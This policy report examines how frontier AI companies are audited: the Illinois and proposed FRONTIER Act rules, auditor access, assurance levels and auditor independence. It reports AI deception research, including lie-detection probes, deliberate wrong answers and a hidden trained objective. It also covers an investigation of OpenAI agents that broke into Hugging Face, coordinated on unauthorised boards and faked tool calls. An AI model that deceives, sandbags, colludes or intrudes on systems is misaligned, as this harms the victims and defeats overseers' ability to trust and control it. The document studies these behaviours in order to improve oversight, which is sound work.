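The statute gives little help in defining what an audit examines, because it mostly requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities and measures against catastrophic risk, both of which the company chooses. The framework must also describe how the company reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before deploying a model. An auditor can check that this review took place without having to agree with its conclusion.

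The ban on false statements could widen what the auditor examines. If a company announces that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with weapons, the auditor may have to check whether they do, because a materially misleading claim about risk management would breach the section. But the ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time, and a company can avoid this check by making only vague claims.

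Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the act as a shift from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes operate as intended. Although a process can operate as intended without making the model safe, the shift is an improvement on California's law, which also requires a large developer to follow its framework but does not require it to hire an outside auditor to check.

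The act also does not specify what period each audit must cover. Developers must have a framework starting on the same day they must hire an auditor, so an auditor who began work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The first report on a full year under the framework could not appear before 2029. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one.

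### The FRONTIER Act's two layers

The July version of the proposed FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo a compliance audit every year, according to the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website. The wording closely follows the Illinois clause, but the audit would cover only the company's framework, not its transparency reports. The Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, so companies would have less freedom to write weak ones. But the bill does not direct the compliance auditor to check whether the framework meets those requirements.

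Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The benchmark is that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. For a single type of catastrophe, the simplest version of this test is:

B > p × L

B is the value of the model's expected benefits over a year, p is the probability that it contributes to a catastrophe in that year, and L is the loss if it does. If an assessor valued the benefits at $50 billion and the loss at $1 trillion, the model would pass with any p below 5%. If the benefits were $200 billion, that threshold would rise to 20%. A more useful model could therefore be much more dangerous and still pass, and an optimistic estimate of its benefits could offset poor safeguards.

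The test also compares totals, so on a literal reading, a company whose model already passes would not have to add a cheap safeguard that halved the remaining risk. The Under Secretary could correct some of this by setting minimum requirements for assessments. Each IVO would also propose its own benchmarks and methods when applying for a licence, and the Under Secretary would have to find them adequate. Two IVOs with different approved methods could still reach different conclusions about the same company.

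The June discussion draft, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defined a single IVO review covering both compliance and adequacy. The July bill separated the two, which lets companies below the highest tier avoid the more demanding assessment. The separation is incomplete, because a very large developer would also have to send the Under Secretary the IVO's conclusion on whether the developer had followed its framework.

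The adequacy assessments might start late. A very large developer would have a year to retain an IVO after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with capacity to take a client, and the bill sets no deadline for that licence.

### Government inspection

In the EU, the regulator can examine models itself. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand that providers of general-purpose models hand over the documents the Act requires them to keep, along with any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

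The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce that risk, so an inspector can ask whether they have done enough. That question is broader than the one Illinois auditors must answer. But the Act sets no schedule for inspections, and a unit with a few dozen staff cannot examine every model closely. A provider could go years without an inspection, whereas large developers in Illinois will be audited every year.

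The SAFE AI Act draft would make government checks routine by placing evaluators inside companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary could also block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar system of resident examiners, modelled on federal supervision of large banks and nuclear power plants. It also cites the Defense Contract Management Agency, whose staff oversee weapons production inside contractors' factories.

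Examiners who are present when a company decides to release a model can object before customers get it, while a yearly auditor may read about the decision months later. But examiners who only tested models would miss other dangers, such as model weights stored on a poorly protected server.

### How much of the company to examine, and how closely

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might find that a public chatbot is well controlled while the company's own researchers use a version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions. The company might also have relaxed a filter or added a tool since the test, so that the tested version differs from the one customers use.

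Safe components can combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation might still complete it when it is split into innocent-looking steps across several conversations. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that auditors examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. Hardware matters because large amounts of unexplained computation could indicate a model the company has not disclosed.

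The Illinois audit already covers much of the company, since the framework must address internal use, governance and the security of unreleased weights. But the act does not specify how confident the auditor must be. One auditor could rely mainly on documents and interviews while another repeats the company's tests, and both might report substantial compliance.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

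| Level | Duration and cost | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Tests of one system found no sign of a given dangerous ability | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
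| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has conducted no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it is trying to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

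At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company says and can conclude little about anything beyond the system tested. At AAL-2, the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence but assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. AAL-2 suits audits of whether a developer followed its framework, because the auditor compares written policies with what staff did.

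The two highest levels are designed to detect deliberate deception. At AAL-3, auditors would have continuous access and could examine any part of the company. AAL-4 would add tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggest it could eventually help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, given investment in standard methods and in protecting company secrets. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they considered both dates uncertain.

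### When findings expire

An audit can become outdated within days. Suppose an Illinois auditor finishes on 31 March 2029, and on 10 April the company gives its model access to customers' email accounts. The act would not require another audit until the following year, so the published report could describe safeguards for a product that has since changed.

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each check according to how quickly the thing being checked changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year and review major events, such as a release or a serious incident, as they happened. Automated monitoring would track fast-changing elements such as filters and software settings. Auditors would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

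The July FRONTIER Act has a version of this for very large developers. The IVO would choose how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. If it decided, based on new information, that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report to the company and the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification to the model.

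The bill also sets deadlines for follow-up. If a company received a regular assessment report on 1 March, it would have until 15 March to tell the IVO how it planned to fix the problems. The IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate, and the Under Secretary would receive the company's response and the IVO's opinion by 31 March. Illinois requires the auditor to recommend ways to improve compliance, but the company does not have to adopt them or reply.

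### A worked example: a weak framework followed perfectly

Suppose a large developer's framework contains one test for biological weapons. Before each release, staff ask the finished product 100 questions with its filters on. A score above 60 stops the release until the head of safety approves it. The new model scores 20 because the filters block most of the questions. The company records the result, publishes every required document and releases the model.

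The model would have scored 85 with the filters off, and a skilled user can get around the filters in an afternoon. Nobody at the company has tried running the test without the filters or getting around them, so the company's public statements about the test are honest. The table assumes that each check applies to this company.

| Check | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Illinois compliance audit | Substantial compliance, no material deviations and sound internal controls |
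| July FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | The same |
| July FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment (proposed) | A material weakness, because the test does not show what a determined user could obtain; the IVO recommends testing without filters |
| EU AI Act inspection | A failure to assess the risk properly, if the AI Office evaluates the model; otherwise nothing |
| SAFE AI Act evaluators (discussion draft) | Failure before release, if the government's standards require tests without filters |
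| AAL-1 audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it | A dangerous ability, because the auditor can switch off the filters and run separate tests |

The AAL-1 auditor provides the least assurance of the four levels but would probably find the danger within weeks. A compliance auditor with years of unrestricted access would only confirm with more certainty that the company had run its inadequate test. A law that required more assurance without changing the auditor's question would therefore do little to reveal the problem.

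The IVO's report might still not stop the company. After identifying the weakness, the assessor would have to decide whether the model's benefits outweighed the risk. An assessor that rated the benefits highly could reach a favourable overall conclusion.

A compliance audit also gives companies a reason to promise less. If this developer had pledged to hire outside experts to attack its filters and then hadn't done so, the Illinois auditor would have reported a deviation. Because the developer left the pledge out, it gets a clean report. If it materially weakened an existing framework, it would have to publish a justification, so readers might notice the change, but the auditor would judge its later conduct against the weaker version.

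### Whether anyone can judge adequacy yet

The main objection to auditing for adequacy is that experts have not agreed on which safeguards are adequate. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises an OpenAI blueprint for federal rules, finding that its most important requirements, including third-party audits and evaluations of severe risks, depend on methods that do not yet exist. An assessor without an accepted method might approve a dangerous model or condemn a safe one, and a favourable report could give the public unjustified confidence.

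Financial auditing is a partial precedent for requiring audits before formal standards exist. In the 1930s, Congress began requiring independent audits of companies that sold securities to the public, but American accountants did not adopt formal generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. The requirement created demand for auditors, whose work helped develop the standards. However, accountants already had long experience of checking company accounts, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes against which to test a safety assessment.

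The objection applies most strongly to certifying that a model is safe. An auditor can often show that a safeguard is inadequate without a general theory of what makes safeguards adequate. In the worked example, a test with the filters on cannot show what happens when someone gets around them, and an auditor can recognize this without an agreed standard. Auditors could start by reporting such failures and put off judging the overall balance of benefits and risks until better methods exist.

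Others want the government to supply the standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, not AI companies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes creating, within six months, a federal scale of AI hazards with required safeguards at each level, modeled on nuclear hazard categories and laboratory biosafety levels.

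A common scale would stop each company from choosing its own definition of danger, and auditors could compare companies more easily. But officials would have the same shortage of reliable tests as private auditors. Six months may be enough to write a first version of the scale, but not to show that its safeguards work.

### Lessons from Europe's platform audits

The EU already requires auditors to apply broad criteria to large online platforms and search engines. Cooley compares the Illinois requirement with the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that act, platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors check whether platforms meet specific duties, such as giving users reasons for removing their posts. They also check whether a platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures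 against systemic risks such as threats to elections or public health.

The Commission's rules require auditors to reach a reasonable level of assurance. Auditors give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. If the opinion is not fully positive, they must recommend changes, and the platform has a month to set out how it will act on them or explain why it will not.

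But reasonable assurance does not define what counts as an effective measure. Under the same rules, the platform gives the auditor a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses for its own compliance. An auditor can challenge those benchmarks, but when the law provides no number or agreed test, it is easiest to start from them. Two platforms could then meet the same duty by different measures and both receive favourable opinions from their auditors.

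Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024. Auditors found breaches of specific duties, so the audits were of some use even though the criteria were unsettled. In some reports, however, auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least from those audits about some of the most disputed questions.

The FRONTIER Act would reduce one of these problems, because assessors would propose the benchmarks and the government would have to approve them. Illinois could make a smaller change by requiring every auditor to answer a few fixed questions, whatever the company's framework says. For example, auditors might have to state whether the company had tested each model without its filters and whether outside specialists had tried to defeat the safeguards. The answer to either question would have exposed the weakness in the biological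 weapons test.

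## Setting the auditor's access to models, records and staff

An auditor needs access to the right material to answer such questions. Test records would show whether a company had ever tried its model without the filters, but the auditor has to run the unfiltered model to learn what it does. Someone therefore has to settle in advance what the company must provide, how quickly, and what happens if it refuses.

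### What each kind of access can show

| Item | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | How the model answers the auditor's own questions | Why it answers that way, and how it answers other people |
| Output probabilities (how strongly the model favoured each word over the alternatives) | How close the model came to a different answer | What caused the preference |
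| Internal activations (numbers the model computes while processing a request) | Possible signs of deception, or of knowledge that the answer left out | Whether those signs are reliable |
| Weights | What further training could bring out, and how easily a thief could strip the safeguards | How well the filters around the company's product work |
| A version without safeguards | Abilities that the safeguards normally hide | Whether the safeguards work |
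| Logs | What the model did, who used it and who opened its files | Anything the company did not record |
| Incident files | When staff learned of an event and how they classified it | Events that staff never noticed |
| Decision records | Who approved a release and on what evidence | Discussions that nobody wrote down |
| Interviews | How staff apply the written rules in practice | Anything staff do not know or will not admit |

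*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information auditors use into four classes. The paper covers internal auditors, who check a company from inside and report to its board, but the classes suit outside auditors too. Structural information includes safety policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes internal reports and the design of controls. Operational information comes from interviews and incident records, and technical information comes from logs, code and tests of the model. An auditor who saw only policies and control designs would know how the company is meant to work, but not whether it works that way. Technical information makes the audit more reliable but increases the damage a leak could do.

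Computing power and time are not evidence, but they limit how much evidence an auditor can gather. Suppose an auditor sends a model n randomly chosen harmful requests and the model refuses them all. If the model's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures is:

(1 − f)^n

If a model wrongly complies with a fraction f of the requests it should refuse, the chance that it refuses n randomly chosen ones in a row falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. To be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one such request in 1,000, the auditor needs about 3,000 refusals in a row. For one in 100,000, the auditor needs about 300,000. If the company allowed 500 requests a day, the smaller test would take six days and the larger one 600 days. The result would apply only to requests like those in the sample, which may not include the ones a skilled attacker would choose.

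### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor sends requests to a model and reads the answers, much as a customer does. Grey-box access adds some other information, such as output probabilities. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internals, including its activations and weights.

People define black-box and grey-box access differently. Goyal and colleagues describe black-box access as seeing only inputs and outputs, but elsewhere in the same paper they also count output probabilities as black-box. An auditor whose contract provides for "grey-box access" without defining it could therefore get much less than expected.

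The three terms also cover only access to the model. An auditor with the weights but no decision records could not tell who had approved a release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and staff, in proportion to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to provide.

Researchers were already debating in 2024 how much access an audit needs. Cen and Alur treated black-box access as a necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* that a thorough audit needs more. An auditor with black-box access sees only the model's answers, and can miss any behaviour that the chosen questions do not trigger.

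Later experiments partly support Casper and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 exercise in which teams looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team limited to black-box access did not. They also cite a 2026 comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that used its text. These studies tested whether internal access helps, but not whether an auditor without it could compensate in other ways.

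### Measuring what access is worth

Goyal, Cen and Ho addressed that question in November 2026. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it learned from, and how many parameters it had. The number of parameters represented the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times to separate real effects from chance.

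| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Data | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, then three hidden layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a swapped answer | 1,500 small classifiers | The same | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | Reply text, word probabilities, then internal states at six depths | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

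The small classifiers choose between two answers, such as approving or rejecting a loan. Their hidden layers are the stages of calculation between the input and the answer. The probes took their input first from the layer nearest the answer, then from layers progressively closer to the input.

**Fairness.** The fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|

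Here f(x) is the model's prediction for case x, and A marks the group. If a model approved 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in the other, the gap would be 0.15. Using a larger probe reduced the average error in estimating the gap by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This small benefit is unsurprising, because an auditor can measure the gap by collecting more of the model's answers.

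In the swapped-answers task, a dishonest developer receives the auditor's question but returns the model's answer to a different one. For the substitute question, the researchers chose a similar input on which the model gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

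Probes that saw only predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they had. On average, adding the raw score raised this by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the answer by a further 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing and the layer nearest the input by 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. That average includes probes that had only one query per model, which did little better than chance. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data made little difference.

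The result also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. When the researchers used a cruder swap that didn't match the model's confidence, the raw score alone was enough to detect it almost perfectly. For a frontier model, the equivalent trick would be to secretly route the auditor's questions to a safer version.

**Lies.** The researchers used an existing set of transcripts in which a user asks a language model whether a simple statement is true, and the model has a separate instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise gets right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives average AUROC scores for the largest probes.

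| Model | 100 transcripts, text and probabilities | 3,000 transcripts, text and probabilities | 100 transcripts, plus one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, plus one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

Nearly all the benefit of internal access came from the hidden layer nearest the output, which added 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts added about 0.17 without access to hidden layers and about 0.06 with it. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger scored at most 0.035 higher.

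### When one resource can replace another

Goyal and colleagues present the trade-offs as level curves, each connecting combinations of access, data and probe size that produce the same score. If a curve runs from little access and many queries to more access and few queries, an auditor can replace one resource with the other.

In their results for Mistral, a probe that used text, probabilities and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.883, and a probe that also used one hidden layer scored 0.884 with only 180 transcripts. An auditor of this model who could not see the hidden layer could therefore compensate with about 2,800 more transcripts. That number is approximate, because these scores are averages and the published curves use the best of the 64 runs.

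How well extra transcripts make up for lack of access to the hidden layer differs widely between models. For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without the hidden layer were about as useful as 100 with it. For Llama and Qwen, even 3,000 without it did not match 100 with it. A law that fixed one level of access after tests on one model could require too much or too little for another. Goyal and colleagues therefore recommend specifying access, data and computing power together for each audit objective.

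The study shows that the right access depends on the question more convincingly than it shows how much access an audit of a frontier model needs. The classifiers in the fairness and swapped-answer tasks take only five inputs, and the largest language model has 72 billion parameters. The researchers did not test access to weights, training data or company records. Their measure of computing power leaves out the computing power needed to run the audited model, which could be the larger share in an audit of a frontier model.

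The probes also learned from examples that researchers had already labelled as lies or honest replies. Auditors rarely have such labels for the behaviour that matters most. When the researchers tested the lie detectors on kinds of lie that were not in the training data, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

In one of these tests, users stated a harmful purpose and asked dangerous multiple-choice questions, and the model sometimes deliberately chose a different answer from its usual one. Probes with full access scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. On Llama, the probe did worse with access to the hidden layers than with text and probabilities alone, perhaps because it had learned details specific to its training examples. But on Qwen, full access raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87 for lies about whether the model knew an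 answer.

The study may also underestimate how many lies an auditor could catch from text alone. The probe received each reply as a compressed count of its words and word fragments, without their order. An auditor who used a capable language model to read the replies might catch more lies without any internal access, and the hidden layer would then add less than these figures suggest.

### What the laws entitle an auditor to see

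The Illinois act, whose audit duty begins in 2028, gives the auditor access to materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The July version of the proposed FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. According to the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, a compliance auditor would get timely access to materials, records, personnel, systems and other information that the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of the documents the company publishes under the act. An IVO would have a similar right for its assessments and continuing monitoring.

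How much access is reasonably necessary depends on what the auditor has to find out. In the earlier example of a company that tested its model only with the filters on, a compliance auditor has to establish whether staff ran the promised test. The company could argue that this does not require access to a version without filters. An IVO assessing whether the test was adequate would have a much stronger case for getting that version.

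The bill's access clauses do not mention weights, activations or the number of queries. They also do not define "timely" or name anyone to settle a disagreement. In a dispute, an auditor looking for deception could cite the gain that Goyal and colleagues found from a single hidden layer, while a company facing a fairness audit could reasonably cite the same results and offer more queries instead.

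The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have adequate access and recommends giving them at least 20 business days. "Adequate" is as open to argument as "reasonably necessary", but a minimum number of days is easy to check. The recommendation covers model evaluations, so it does not settle how long an auditor should have to examine a year of company records.

The FRONTIER Act would set different disclosure rules for its two kinds of assessor. An IVO would have to describe in its report any material limit on its scope, access or information. A compliance auditor would have to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, but the bill does not expressly require it to list what it could not access. Readers might learn that the auditor had examined the test records but not that the company had refused to let it interview the testers.

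### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

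METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only undergoing tests?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the hacking test contribute to their behaviour?

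OpenAI asked for the question about the test's design. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the company's plans to prevent a repeat. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that METR had urged independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour. This investigation, however, could describe the attack in detail but could not explain what in the models' training had led to it.

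OpenAI also chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July. The review did not cover agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, although they had records of what it had done. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted this model and that its own researchers could not use it either. There may have been good safety reasons for this, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the task under different conditions to see what changed the agents' behaviour.

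They also couldn't access data from OpenAI's infrastructure directly and had to request it. On their first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had found these with a simple search for agents that used the main message board.

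The investigators then checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An auditor could run a similar check on incident files or access logs by sampling entries from one source and looking for their matches in another.

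Even a complete set of records can be unreliable. Agents had faked tool calls (commands to other software) in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the investigators found only small and obvious cases.

Computing power mattered more here than in the experiments with probes. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits to have AI agents read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that had initially hindered their work. But about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

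Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke to the investigators in some depth. METR describes the company as very forthcoming, and OpenAI extended the work from a planned two days to six. The extra days and data greatly improved the findings, but the investigators got them only because OpenAI was willing to provide them. A less cooperative company could have ended the work after two days, when the investigators had fewer than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually reviewed. OpenAI also kept the power to remove non-public information from the published report.

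### Writing access into a contract

According to Brundage and colleagues, developers usually grant outside assessors access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. A contract can make up for much of the vagueness in the laws if the parties agree on the details before the auditor finds anything that could embarrass the developer.

The audit contract can start by listing what the auditor may access. It would identify each model version, including any without safeguards, and state how many queries the auditor can make and which activations it can see. It would specify which logs and decision records the company must provide, and for what dates, and let the auditor choose whom to interview. A budget for computing power would prevent the company from granting access to a model but allowing too few queries to test it. The auditor would also need a way to add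 items to the list, because an unexpected finding can make other records important. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as issues emerge.

Specific response times define what counts as "timely". The parties might allow two business days for an existing document and five for a model version that engineers have to prepare. If the company missed a deadline, the request would go to a named executive, and the audit would be extended by the length of the delay.

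A record of refusals would include what the auditor asked for, the company's reason for refusing, who made the decision and what the company offered instead. The auditor would then judge whether the substitute was enough to answer the same question. More queries might be an adequate substitute for internal access in a fairness audit, but not if the auditor suspected that the company was replacing the model's answers.

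The contract should also require the auditor to disclose in its report any limits on its access and how they affected its conclusions. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues for "audit cards", a standard format that includes the type and level of access an evaluator had. Such disclosure is useful in METR's report because it lets readers see which questions the investigators could not examine and why.

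Suppose an auditor in Illinois asks for a model without its filters, under a contract that gives the company five business days to respond. On the fifth day the company refuses, citing security, and offers 10,000 extra queries to the public version. The auditor records the refusal and runs the extra queries. Its report states that the filters blocked nearly all the harmful requests the auditor tried, and that the auditor could not establish what the model would do if someone got around them. Without the disclosure duty, the report might have mentioned only the successful tests.

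A company might still prefer a disclosed gap in the audit's evidence to a damaging finding. Financial auditors can decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts when they cannot get enough evidence about something important, and an AI auditor could have the same right. A company that withheld the evidence for a central promise in its framework would then get no finding of substantial compliance, so it would have a stronger reason to provide access.

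## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

An auditor that refuses to find a company compliant may lose the client. Under the Illinois act and the White House accord, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The July FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose, but the largest would have to choose from government-licensed assessors.

### Four ways to arrange the checking

| Who does the checking | Advantage | Weakness | Where it applies |
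|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor the developer hires | Work can start quickly, with specialists suited to the company's models | The auditor may soften its findings to keep the client | Illinois from 2028; White House accord (voluntary) |
| An auditor the regulator assigns | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor | The regulator must know who is competent and free of conflicts | EU AI Act (in force), when the Commission appoints experts |
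| Government staff | They have no client to lose and can use classified information | Specialists are hard to recruit, and politicians may interfere | EU AI Act (in force); SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
| An industry body | It knows the technology and can spread lessons between companies | It depends on the companies it checks | Only suggestions so far |

Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese laboratories could review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people consider this unlikely because the leading companies compete fiercely.

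American nuclear operators have reviewed one another since 1979, when the Three Mile Island accident led them to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams include staff from other operators and visit each plant about every two years, and a poor rating can raise the plant's insurance costs. But the operators mostly don't compete for the same customers, and they all suffer if one of them has an accident. An AI company reviewed this way would show its research to the rivals best able to copy it. A government regulator also inspects the nuclear plants, so the industry has never relied on peer review alone.

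### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the strongest evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers made several changes at once:

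- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of honest measurements.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, a step called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

In the control group, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, while back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding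 more honest auditors.

An AI company's auditor has the same conflict of interest, and it may be stronger. An auditor whose only clients were four frontier developers paying equal fees would lose a quarter of its income if one of them left. But AI evaluators depend on their reputations among researchers and may be less willing to invent results than some of the Gujarat auditors were.

Back-checks are harder to apply to an AI company's safeguards than to chimney smoke. A second team can measure the smoke again and compare the numbers, but competent assessors might disagree in good faith about whether safeguards are adequate. Back-checks would suit a compliance audit better, because a second team can establish whether the company ran a test on the date the auditor gave.

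Rechecking even a small sample of an auditor's work could deter carelessness or dishonesty. Suppose an auditor reports that a company ran all 12 tests it promised, but the company skipped three. If a second team rechecks two of the 12 at random, it has a 45% chance of picking at least one that the company skipped. If it rechecks four, the chance rises to 75%.

Random assignment would also be difficult because there are only a handful of qualified auditors, and some have ties to particular developers. A regulator could instead draw at random from a short list for each company that excludes auditors with conflicts of interest. A levy on developers could supply the central fund, but a flat fee would not suit companies of very different sizes. Because Duflo and colleagues tested all their changes together, their results don't show whether a law could get most of the benefit by copying only one,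 such as the back-checks.

### Independence rules in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois and the July FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose its auditor but set conditions. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, its pay may not depend on its findings, and it must have demonstrated competence.

These rules would prevent a company from hiring one of its own shareholders as its auditor or paying a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor could still want next year's contract. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services, so it could lose about $52 million a year if it fell out with Enron. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. The next year Congress barred accounting firms from selling many other services to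 companies they audit and set up a board to inspect auditors' work.

An AI evaluator could have the same conflict if it helped design the safeguards it later audited. Desai (2026) gives this example in *Schellman CEO* and argues that assessors should disclose their commercial relationships before they start, use defined criteria and have their work independently reviewed. She also recommends accreditation, in which an outside body checks an assessor's competence and impartiality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit if customers or governments demanded accreditation. Her point about conflicts is still sound, since it would also restrict what firms like hers could sell.

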